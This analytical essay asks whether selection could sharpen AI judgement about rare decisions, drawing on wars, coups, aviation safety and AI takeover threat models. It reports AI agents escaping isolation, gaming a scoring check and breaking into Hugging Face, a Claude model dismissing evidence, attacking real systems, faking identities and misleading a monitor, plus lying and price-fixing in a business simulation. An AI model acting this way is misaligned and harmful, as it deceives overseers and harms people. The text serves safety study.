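Loyal users cannot keep a model in service for long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company withdraws models from customers. Judging by the dates in their names, Claude models from mid-2024 onwards that have since been retired lasted about 12 to 16 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, dates from September 2025 and was retired in November 2026. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so it would retire a model that gave excellent long-term advice on much the same schedule as one that gave poor advice.

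### What customers pay for

Programming is the clearest case of a skill that the market rewards quickly. A programmer can run code within minutes and see whether it works. Programming made up nearly half of recent usage in Demirer and colleagues' data. People using models for programming moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 immediately after each release, until a model from xAI took the lead. Those using models for marketing and trivia were slower to switch. Those using them for role-play, which was also very popular, mostly chose less capable models.

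The evidence on price is mixed. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. In April 2026 they handled 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but received 15% of what customers spent there, according to Borri and colleagues. Low prices evidently attract a lot of work, but many customers pay far more for something the test scores don't measure.

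Estimates of how usage responds to price also vary. Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across different models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Demirer's team compared companies hosting the same open model and found that a 10% lower price was associated with slightly over 10% more usage. Borri's team repeated that comparison with more detailed data and found no significant effect. Speed seems to matter too, since hosts that run a model faster charge more for it.

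The reasons buyers give for choosing models mostly match their behaviour. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, businesses said they switched models more for better performance than for lower prices. In the previous year, 11% had changed supplier and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. "Performance" here presumably means success at tasks the buyer can check.

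### Votes, flattery and attachment

Developers also compete for users' approval, which they can give within seconds. On the website LMArena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. Voters tend to favour longer answers with more elaborate formatting, so the site introduced a way to adjust for style.

LMArena's rankings became valuable publicity, so developers had a reason to optimise for them. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned for conversation took second place, but the version Meta released to the public ranked much lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues that year, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study.

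Testing many versions and publishing only the best score would raise a developer's ranking even if all the versions were equally good. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. Luck can make the best record among thousands of mutual funds look like skill in the same way.

Users' approval can mislead a developer, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was wrong with its behaviour, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began to withdraw the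 update within three days of release, after many public complaints.

Feedback worked quickly here because the flattery was blatant and people could share examples of it. Loss of customers did not drive the correction, and users' ratings had favoured the flattery. A model that mildly agreed with people's overconfident retirement plans would receive good ratings for years, and none of its replies would be blatant enough to share.

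Users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested that they missed the old model's warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI removed it in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In Lo and Zhao's model, people similarly restore the AI systems that help them, but many of these users wanted GPT-4o back because they liked its manner.

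### A simulated year in business

Simulations might let competition reward longer-term skill, because they can fit a year of decisions into a much shorter test. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to stay consistent over thousands of steps, and early mistakes can affect everything that follows.

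In the first version of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, the best model finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human who tried the task once. But that average doesn't show how badly the model sometimes failed. In one run it decided that its business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Scores rose quickly once developers began to mention the test when they launched new models. A later version covers a simulated year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record at the time with a final balance of about $8,000. Andon Labs reported that the model had promised refunds it did not pay, lied to suppliers and, in a version with several competing businesses, agreed prices with its rivals. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance.

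These tests are a partial exception to the rule that competition rewards only quick results. They reward memory, planning and consistent behaviour over many steps, and a developer can repeat them before choosing which model to release. But a simulated year contains only the consequences its designers thought to include. If cheated customers cannot sue or warn others, the test rewards a strategy that might ruin a real business later. A few runs can also miss a rare disaster. If a model bankrupts the business in one run out of 50, there is a 90% chance that five runs will include no bankruptcy.

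### Rare failures and rare events

The market exposes some rare failures better than such tests do, because popular models handle so many requests. If a model has tens of millions of conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations affects thousands of people daily. Developers can collect the complaints and correct the fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Having many users does not help test how a model handles rare situations. If financial crises arrive at random, once every ten years on average, a model that stays in service for 14 months has only an 11% chance of being in use when one begins. Millions of people might ask it for advice during the crisis, but all their results would depend on that one event. Most models will be retired before there is any evidence of how they behave in a crisis, apart from simulations and the occasional security incident. Judgement about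 plans that take years is even harder to test, since no retired Claude model from the past two years was in service long enough for a customer to see the result of a two-year plan.

Developers last longer than models, so they could in principle build a reputation for sound advice. Demirer and colleagues suggest reputation as one reason customers pay so much more for closed models. But OpenRouter's data include only ten developers of closed models, and no new ones appeared between April and December 2025. Each developer also changes its models and training methods so often that its record from five years ago may be a poor guide to what it sells today.

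## Rare decisions by states, coup plotters and safety organisations

AI models are retired too soon for anyone to judge their long-term advice. States and armies last much longer, but they rarely make some of their most important decisions. Most governments start a war less than once in a generation, and most officers never take part in a coup. Whether selection can improve such decisions depends on how many attempts the whole population makes and what happens to those who fail.

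### Counting selection events

A selection event is an attempt whose result can remove an actor or help it spread. Over a given period,

selection events = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × years

If 100 states each start a war once every 50 years, they start 200 wars in a century. But old results become less useful because successors copy imperfectly and conditions change. If results lose 5% of their value each year, those from 20 years ago count for only 36% as much as new ones, and even an endless record is worth only 20 years (1/0.05) of new results. The 100 states therefore never have more than the equivalent of 40 new wars to draw on.

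The number of events needed depends on how much the two methods differ in success rate. Distinguishing a method that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time takes about 390 attempts with each. If the better method works 80% of the time, about 40 attempts with each are enough.

Cumulative selection needs many rounds in each line of descent, as well as a large total number of attempts. Suppose one method succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, every failure removes an actor, and copies of the survivors fill the gaps. Each round then multiplies the ratio of actors using the better method to those using the other by 1.2, so the better method needs about 25 rounds to spread from 1% to half of the population. With one attempt every 50 years, that would take more than 1,200 years. If 5% of its users also lost the better method each year, it would die out.

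### How seldom states die

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. No world government protects states, so those that look after themselves badly suffer, and others imitate those that do well. Waltz expected competition to discipline leaders, so he did not assume that they are rational. *Reckless States and Realism*, by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, objects that if states are reckless as often as Waltz assumes, the world must be more competitive than his theory describes.

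This discipline seldom eliminates a state. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to a review of a book on state death by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. That is a loss of less than 0.4% a year over about 190 years, compared with nearly 10% a year for British businesses. Losing nearly half of the states over the whole period supplies at most one bit of information.

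A state's survival depends partly on geography. Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to disappear. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, and better government in Warsaw would not have changed Poland's location between them.

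Since 1945 a norm against conquest has protected even weak states. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a foreign coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Fazal warns that violent state death could become common again if the norm erodes.

The number of state deaths also depends on how death is defined. In *How States Die*, Lemke redefines both states and their deaths, and counts Somalia as having died in 1991 although it remained a recognised state. More states count as failures under a broader definition, but a collapsed state that keeps its seat at the United Nations has not been replaced by a better-run one.

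Waltz also relied on imitation, which works much faster than removal. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, other armies copied the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned future wars. France had survived, and its army also copied the general staff after its officers studied why they had lost.

### Do states choose their wars better?

If experience improved decisions about war, we might expect states that start wars to win more of them over time. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, examined 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They assume that states start wars intending to win. These are their results, averaged over two databases:

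| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

States still kept starting wars at a steady or rising rate. Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation has increased and that states are not learning how rarely war now benefits those that start it.

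The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The databases list different initiators for 22 of the wars, and one lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it took the first military action. Under another set of definitions, initiators won 53% of wars after 1900, down from 75%. With only 23 wars since 1945, luck alone could easily move the rate by ten percentage points. Lindley and Schildkraut also cite work by Wang and Ray on wars involving great powers. Initiators won 52% to 56% of those wars in the three centuries after 1495, 74% in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth.

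A more basic difficulty is that a state certain of defeat has good reason to give in before the fighting starts. Suppose aggressors make 100 threats, of which 60 would lead to easy victories and 40 to even contests. If every threat ends in war, the aggressors win 80% of their wars. If the 60 weak targets learn to recognise their position and give in, only the even contests remain and the aggressors win 50%. The aggressors' win rate falls even though their judgement is no worse, because the targets' judgement has improved.

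A war can also serve a leader's purpose even if he loses it. Many historians think Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in 1973 to force negotiations over lost territory, not expecting a military victory. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would still have preferred to win, and that nobody has shown that leaders increasingly want to lose.

*War Initiation and Selection by Consequences* (Nevin, 1996) found that between 1495 and 1990 states started a larger share of their wars after a series of wins and a smaller share after a series of losses. Losers were also quite likely to start a war 20 to 24 years after their defeat. Nevin regards war-making as a cultural practice that victory and defeat select, much as reward and punishment shape an individual's behaviour. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms this is closer to learning, since the same states change what they do. The change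 is in how often states fight, not in how well they judge their chances.

The delay of 20 to 24 years may reflect how long people who remember a defeat take to leave office. If so, it is about right to discount the experience of past wars by 5% a year. The 79 wars average 0.45 a year, so at any time states have the equivalent of about nine fresh wars to learn from.

### Coup plotters and the rulers who watch them

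Coups are more frequent than wars, and they are the nearest human parallel to an AI's attempt to seize power. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

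That is about 7.5 coup attempts a year. If the evidence from each attempt loses 5% of its weight every year, the record is equivalent to about 150 recent attempts. If half of those used one method and half another, an analyst could reliably detect a difference in success rates of about 22 percentage points, but would probably miss a smaller one.

It is unclear whether coup plotters have become more successful. In Powell and Thyne's data, the success rate peaked around 1970 and 1980, fell until the end of the century and then rose, with 12 successes in 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010. If the true rate were still 50%, 18 attempts would produce at least 12 successes about one time in eight. *As in Myanmar, Coups are Becoming More Successful, and More Sophisticated* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2021) quotes a later analysis by Thyne and Powell in which the success rate over the past decade or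 so was far higher than before. But Pew Research Center, using a different database, reported in 2017 that the rate had fallen over time.

Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of attempted coups, or 41% of all cases if conspiracies count as failures.

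A higher success rate for coups would not prove that plotters had become more skilled. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, coup attempts fell from around a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010. The success rate could rise because plotters now wait for better opportunities, or because governments stop the weakest plots before they begin.

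Selection can do little to build skill among plotters, because few of them try twice. Those who fail often end up dead, in prison or in exile, and those who succeed become rulers with an interest in preventing the next coup. Even the 94 countries with at least one coup attempt averaged only about one every 12 years. New plotters therefore have to learn from other people's coups.

Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell argue on allAfrica that coup plotters do imitate successful coups, though slowly. In 1952 a group of Egyptian officers called the Free Officers overthrew the king. Officers elsewhere in the region admired them but waited until Gamal Abdel Nasser, the group's leader, had become a hero across the Arab world and the rewards were clear. The first successful imitation came in Iraq in 1958, and others followed in Yemen, Libya and Sudan between 1962 and 1969. Studies that look for imitation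 only within one to three years would miss these coups.

Other scholars doubt that coups spread in this way. Ben Hammou and Powell cite Naunihal Singh, who thinks that recent African plotters draw more on their own countries' histories and that coups cluster because neighbouring countries share problems such as insurgency and weak government. Africa had 11 successful coups and five failed ones between 2020 and December 2025, too few to settle the question.

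Rulers study coups as well. Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered several plots inspired by the Free Officers, and the United States and Britain helped to protect friendly monarchies. Some rulers set up rival armed forces that can block a coup, a practice called counterbalancing. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster (2017) found in *Counterbalancing, spatial dependence, and peer group effects* that from 1976 to 2005 rulers copied this practice from countries with similar experience of coups.

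Rulers who sideline powerful officers or create competing forces to protect themselves can provoke the challenge they fear, the Council on Foreign Relations warns in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*. Rulers with experience of staging a coup can still face one. In August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought for several hours against a military government that had taken power in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

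Coup plotters and rulers can read the same books. Two of the sources that Powell and Thyne used to build their dataset are practical guides to staging a coup, by Edward Luttwak and Gregor Ferguson. If both sides improve at the same pace, the success rate can stay near 50% however skilled they become, but it would also stay there if neither had learned anything.

### Near misses that look like successes

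The better safety organisations do their work, the fewer failures they see. NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times and lost two shuttles with their crews. No rival fleet could grow at NASA's expense, so improvement had to come from people inside the agency who understood the dangers.

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn from such scarce experience. An organisation can examine each rare event in more detail and from more points of view, or it can simulate experience by working through events that nearly happened or might have happened. Both depend on interpretation, and a group can easily agree on a wrong explanation.

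Near misses are especially easy to misread. A narrowly avoided collision is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots can avoid them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. An agency that promotes managers by such ratings will select lucky risk-takers along with careful managers.

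In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices because the danger felt smaller. NASA's managers reacted similarly when foam from the fuel tank struck shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster. They came to regard the foam as a maintenance problem, and in 2003 a piece of it fatally damaged *Columbia*.

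How people interpret a near miss can change its effect on them. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Schneier quotes a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in which people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

### How aviation pools its failures

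Suppose an airline makes 500 flights a day and the typical risk of a fatal accident is one in five million flights. The airline can expect one such accident every 27 years. If it were twice as dangerous as its rivals, it could still easily go 15 years without a crash, and customers would have no way to tell. Competition for passengers could hardly reward safer airlines on the basis of their crash records.

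Pooling minor incidents provides many more cases to learn from. If a dangerous misunderstanding between pilots and controllers occurs once in 10,000 flights, this airline will have about 18 a year, and an industry with 35 million flights a year will have 3,500.

A crash in 1974 showed American regulators what happens when airlines don't pool their safety warnings. A TWA crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

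The government responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has since collected more than two million reports. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the regulator waives some penalties for people who promptly report unintentional errors. Pilots can therefore describe a mistake with less risk to their careers. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how common a problem is, but a few detailed accounts may be enough to reveal it.

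Aviation also uses both of March and colleagues' methods. Investigators spend months reconstructing a single crash from flight recorders and wreckage, and pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators. The statistician Arnold Barnett estimates that a passenger's risk of death per flight worldwide fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Pooling explains only part of that improvement, because engines, navigation and weather forecasts also got better. Selection between airlines probably explains very little of it, because airlines usually survive their crashes and their rivals adopt the same safety rules.

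### Why study needs a model of causes

Levitt and March (1988) also distinguish learning from selection, but admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. The cases here differ in how much others can learn from a failure. In a crash, selection acts only on the loss of the aircraft, while an investigator can also find out which valve stuck and why the crew missed it.

Researchers cannot rely on counting alone either. Mossel and Ohannessian's *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2019) proves that no method can reliably estimate the total probability of outcomes not yet seen in a sample to within a given percentage for every possible distribution. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about how the rare outcomes relate to the common ones.

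Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare disaster by breaking it into parts. If an accident requires two safeguards to fail at once, and each independently fails once in 100 uses, accidents happen once in 10,000 uses. Engineers would need about 100,000 uses to see ten accidents, but only about 1,000 tests of each safeguard to see it fail ten times. But if one fault can disable both safeguards, the true risk could be as high as one in 100.

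This method becomes more important as a system becomes safer. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* describes how most driving data contain very little information about dangerous events, and each improvement in safety makes those events rarer. Developers of self-driving cars therefore need simulations or other artificial tests, whose results are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

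The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a wrong assumption can survive even in aviation. Boeing assumed that if a faulty sensor made the plane's software push the nose down, pilots would quickly recognise the problem and switch off the motor responsible. In October 2018 a Lion Air crew did so only after an extra pilot in the cockpit helped them. They landed safely, but their written report left out important details. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people. Boeing and regulators studied the accident but kept the model in service, and another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first.

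## Whether selection could prepare an AI for a first takeover attempt

A takeover attempt here means an action by one or more AI systems to gain power that humans could not take back. An AI making the first attempt would have no earlier case to learn from, whereas Boeing had the first 737 MAX crash to study, though the company misread it. The attempt would also be close to a one-shot decision, because developers would presumably shut down a system that tried and failed.

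### The five premises applied to a takeover

The general argument for selection rests on five premises, most of which do not hold for a first takeover attempt. The first premise might hold, since AI systems probably differ in how well they would judge such an attempt, although nobody can measure the differences.

The second premise is that competence affects survival. Customers choose models for their programming ability, price and manner, none of which depends on knowing when humans could no longer stop an AI. A model that openly showed this knowledge might spread less, because its developer would have reason to withdraw it. In Price's equation, the covariance between fitness and judgement about takeovers is therefore close to zero or negative.

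The next two premises require successful examples to copy and many rounds of copying, but there have been no successful AI takeovers. An AI making the first attempt would necessarily have no earlier success to copy. The last premise, that the future resembles the past, is also doubtful, because developers keep changing their models and safeguards.

Selection therefore cannot prepare an AI for a takeover directly. It might do so indirectly, through skills it favours for other reasons, a general ability to learn, the record of human attempts to seize power, or smaller AI attempts that fail.

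### Skills from ordinary work

Customers pay for many of the skills a takeover would require, such as finding flaws in software, persuading people and coordinating large teams. Developers reward these skills in training, so an AI could become excellent at each one without anyone selecting for takeovers.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far such skills can carry over. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on security tests, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up the work, some became coordinators, and agents running out of time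 passed their notes to successors. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain this behaviour.

A takeover would also require an AI to judge whether all the parts of its plan would work together. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, has a 60% chance of succeeding (0.95^10). An AI that believed each step had a 99% chance would put the whole plan at 90%. Ordinary work gives an AI many chances to improve the steps, but it seldom penalises this overconfidence, because a programmer can usually repeat a step that fails. Some steps may also affect each other in ways that testing them separately would not reveal, as in the Castle Bravo explosion.

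### Learning when there is only one try

A general learner might work out what a takeover requires even if nothing had selected for that knowledge. People learned to reach the Moon without being selected for it, but they had plenty of feedback. The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how AI agents learn with very little feedback. Each agent could submit its answer only once and then stopped running, so it never found out its score.

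Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by simply submitting its answer. Instead, the agents spent days trying to fool the check, which led to the break-in.

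The agents partly got around the lack of feedback. Some that were running out of time volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might give the others useful information. When one experiment seemed to have ended a volunteer's run permanently, others warned everyone not to repeat it. Even so, agents still believed in the check after days of this shared research.

The agents also drew confident conclusions from little evidence. After several unexplained restarts, one agent announced that the restarts followed a regular schedule and told others to prepare for the next one. Its prediction was wrong, and other agents soon corrected it. Another agent invited objections to a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Many agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task, but this rarely limited what they did, and none tried to tell a human.

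### Ignoring inconvenient evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that the systems were real.

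Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but did so less well while pursuing a goal. A second model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued the attack when researchers restarted the episode from earlier points.

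The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests that July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in models from other companies.

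Errors like these could lead an AI planning a takeover to attack too early, or to wait too long because it overestimated its opponents. The Claude models discounted evidence that should have stopped them, while OpenAI's agents took great trouble over a safeguard that did not exist.

The incidents are better evidence about judgement than about any wish to take over. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass their tests. All the incidents happened in security tests without the usual safeguards, and many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which encouraged cheating. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes.

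### Lessons from human and AI failures

A model trained on a large share of human writing has far more accounts of coups, wars and revolutions to draw on than any human plotter had. But most coup plotters were officers with soldiers to command, and all of them faced opponents who might change sides. An AI would start with different strengths and weaknesses, so the success rate of coups is weak evidence about its chances. The AI could still learn from history how institutions react in a crisis and how long officials take to recognise a threat, though defenders can study the same history.

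The record of AI failures is more relevant and is growing. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could analyse it, and later models may learn from such documents. Agents can also leave lessons for each other. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent in its tests posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused some of the accounts and material it had left behind.

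AISI ran its tests 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs, including nine of these ten, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no lasting harm, but warned that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were alert.

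An AI that could study many such failures might learn which mistakes to avoid. But small attempts are limited practice for a takeover, because governments facing an open attempt to seize power would respond differently from a maintainer rejecting one piece of code.

### Corrections are also selection

Developers learn from failed attempts too. After a model misbehaves, they may retrain it, or test several versions and keep the one that behaves best. These corrections are a form of selection, or work much like one, but they act only on behaviour developers can observe.

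Suppose 40 of 100 candidate models would seize power if they saw a good opportunity. Tests expose 30 of them, and the developer discards those. The dangerous share falls from 40% to 14% (10 of the remaining 70), but repeating the same tests will not help, because the remaining ten pass them. Some of the ten may have passed because they recognised the tests or judged that the opportunity was too poor. In that case, the developer has selected patient models over reckless ones, which is the closest that selection comes to preparing an AI for a takeover.

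It is unclear how far real corrections have this effect. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The result therefore may not predict what they would do in a real environment.

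Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement may come from better training, or the models may have become more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic offers some evidence that training is the cause. Biased reasoning has become less common across successive models, and more training on good conduct reduced it in a test that the company had kept out of training.

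Other evidence is more concerning. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Anthropic also found that a system for monitoring its models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's explanations convinced the monitor that nothing was real. A developer who used that monitor to select models would have kept Mythos 5.

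### Why the first to act may be overconfident

If many AI systems consider a takeover, the first to try will tend to be one that greatly overestimates its chances. Log-odds are a convenient way to measure such errors. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0 and a 10% chance has log-odds of about −2.2.

Suppose an attempt has a true success chance of 10%. Each system's estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds, and a system acts if it estimates its chances at 50% or more. An error of one unit would turn 10% into 23%, which is not enough. A system has to err by at least 2.2 units in the optimistic direction, which happens with a probability of about 1.4%. But if 100 systems make independent errors, the chance that at least one acts is

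1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 0.76

or about three in four. The attempt would then have a 90% chance of failing. The result depends strongly on the true chance of success:

| True chance of success | One system acts | At least one of 100 acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.16% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 76% |
| 20% | 8.3% | over 99.9% |

If the true chance rises gradually and each system's error stays the same, the first attempt will more likely than not come before that chance reaches 8%.

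Shared weights weaken this effect, because copies of one model may make the same error. If the 100 systems are copies of five models, and all copies of a model make the same judgment, the chance that any of them acts when the true chance of success is 10% falls from 76% to 7%. With a single model, it falls to 1.4%. But shared weights can also spread a bias. If training makes a model overestimate its chances by one unit on average, the chance that it acts rises from 1.4% to about 12%, and all its copies may act together. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents made the same mistake of believing in a check that did not exist. About 95% of them ran on one model, although they could also have picked up the belief from each other's messages.

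Caution also reduces the danger if the systems' estimates are accurate enough. If systems act only when they estimate a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent systems acts falls from 76% to less than 0.1%. But if their errors are also twice as large, that chance returns to 76%.

The blogger titotal (2024) made a similar argument about timing in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video game player who charges into battle before his team is ready. In a simple simulation, 1,000 hostile AI systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need. The correct answer is ten, and the estimates have a standard deviation of two years. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. With ten systems, it comes after about 7.5 years. The first attacker has a decent chance of being fully prepared only if there are as few as three systems.

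In a second simulation, developers release better models over five years. Later models need less preparation and estimate more accurately how much they need, but the first attack typically comes after 1.7 years, from an early model that needed another 7.6 years of preparation. titotal warns against taking these numbers seriously. The argument requires at least some systems to attack before they are nearly certain of success. They may have reason to, since humans could discover their plans or a rival AI could act first.

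### Warnings and the defenders' only try

titotal concludes that incompetent early attempts would alert humans to the danger while there was still time to act. Governments and the public reacted strongly to the September 11 attacks and the Chernobyl disaster, although each killed far fewer people than a takeover might. If most advanced AI systems were hostile, there would be many such warnings. If hostile systems were rare, there would be fewer warnings but more friendly systems to help defend against them.

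There might be no warning if AI abilities suddenly increased from harmless to overwhelming, which titotal considers extremely unlikely. There might also be no warning if AI systems learned to conceal their intentions and judge their chances accurately before they were able to win. Competition does not directly select for this judgement, so it would have to come mainly from general ability or from corrections that remove only reckless systems. The 2026 incidents suggest that general ability had not yet made the agents' judgement reliable, but they cannot show how quickly that judgement will improve.

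Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, reply that humans would face a one-shot decision too. Researchers sometimes call this the first critical try, meaning the first time humans must control an AI capable of defeating them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy attempt that left its opponents time to respond. Any failed attempts would come from weaker systems, and defences that stopped those might not stop a stronger one.

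Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people can learn from a failure only if their plans were already close to working. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Alchemists, by contrast, saw colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was poisoning them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to the alchemists because the companies retrain a model until it rarely misbehaves but cannot explain why it misbehaved.

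The incidents of 2026 support part of this comparison. The organisations involved have learned more about how to contain such models than about why the models misbehave. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single one, and its tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. But the organisations identified several failures in their own precautions. AISI, for example, is restricting internet access during tests and introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

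People may also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then arguing that they must quickly build better AI for defence. They point out that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after the COVID-19 pandemic, even though experts could not rule out that a laboratory accident caused it. In 2025 they described the response to earlier signs of danger from AI as little more than a shrug. The response to the 2026 incidents has been stronger, including outside investigations and Anthropic's support for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development.

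Early failures make a later takeover less likely only if defenders improve faster than AI systems do. If ten attempts each have a 10% chance of success and nothing changes between them, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one succeeds. If defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls to 19%. If AI systems learn faster and the chance doubles after each failure, the chance of at least one success reaches 57% within three attempts.
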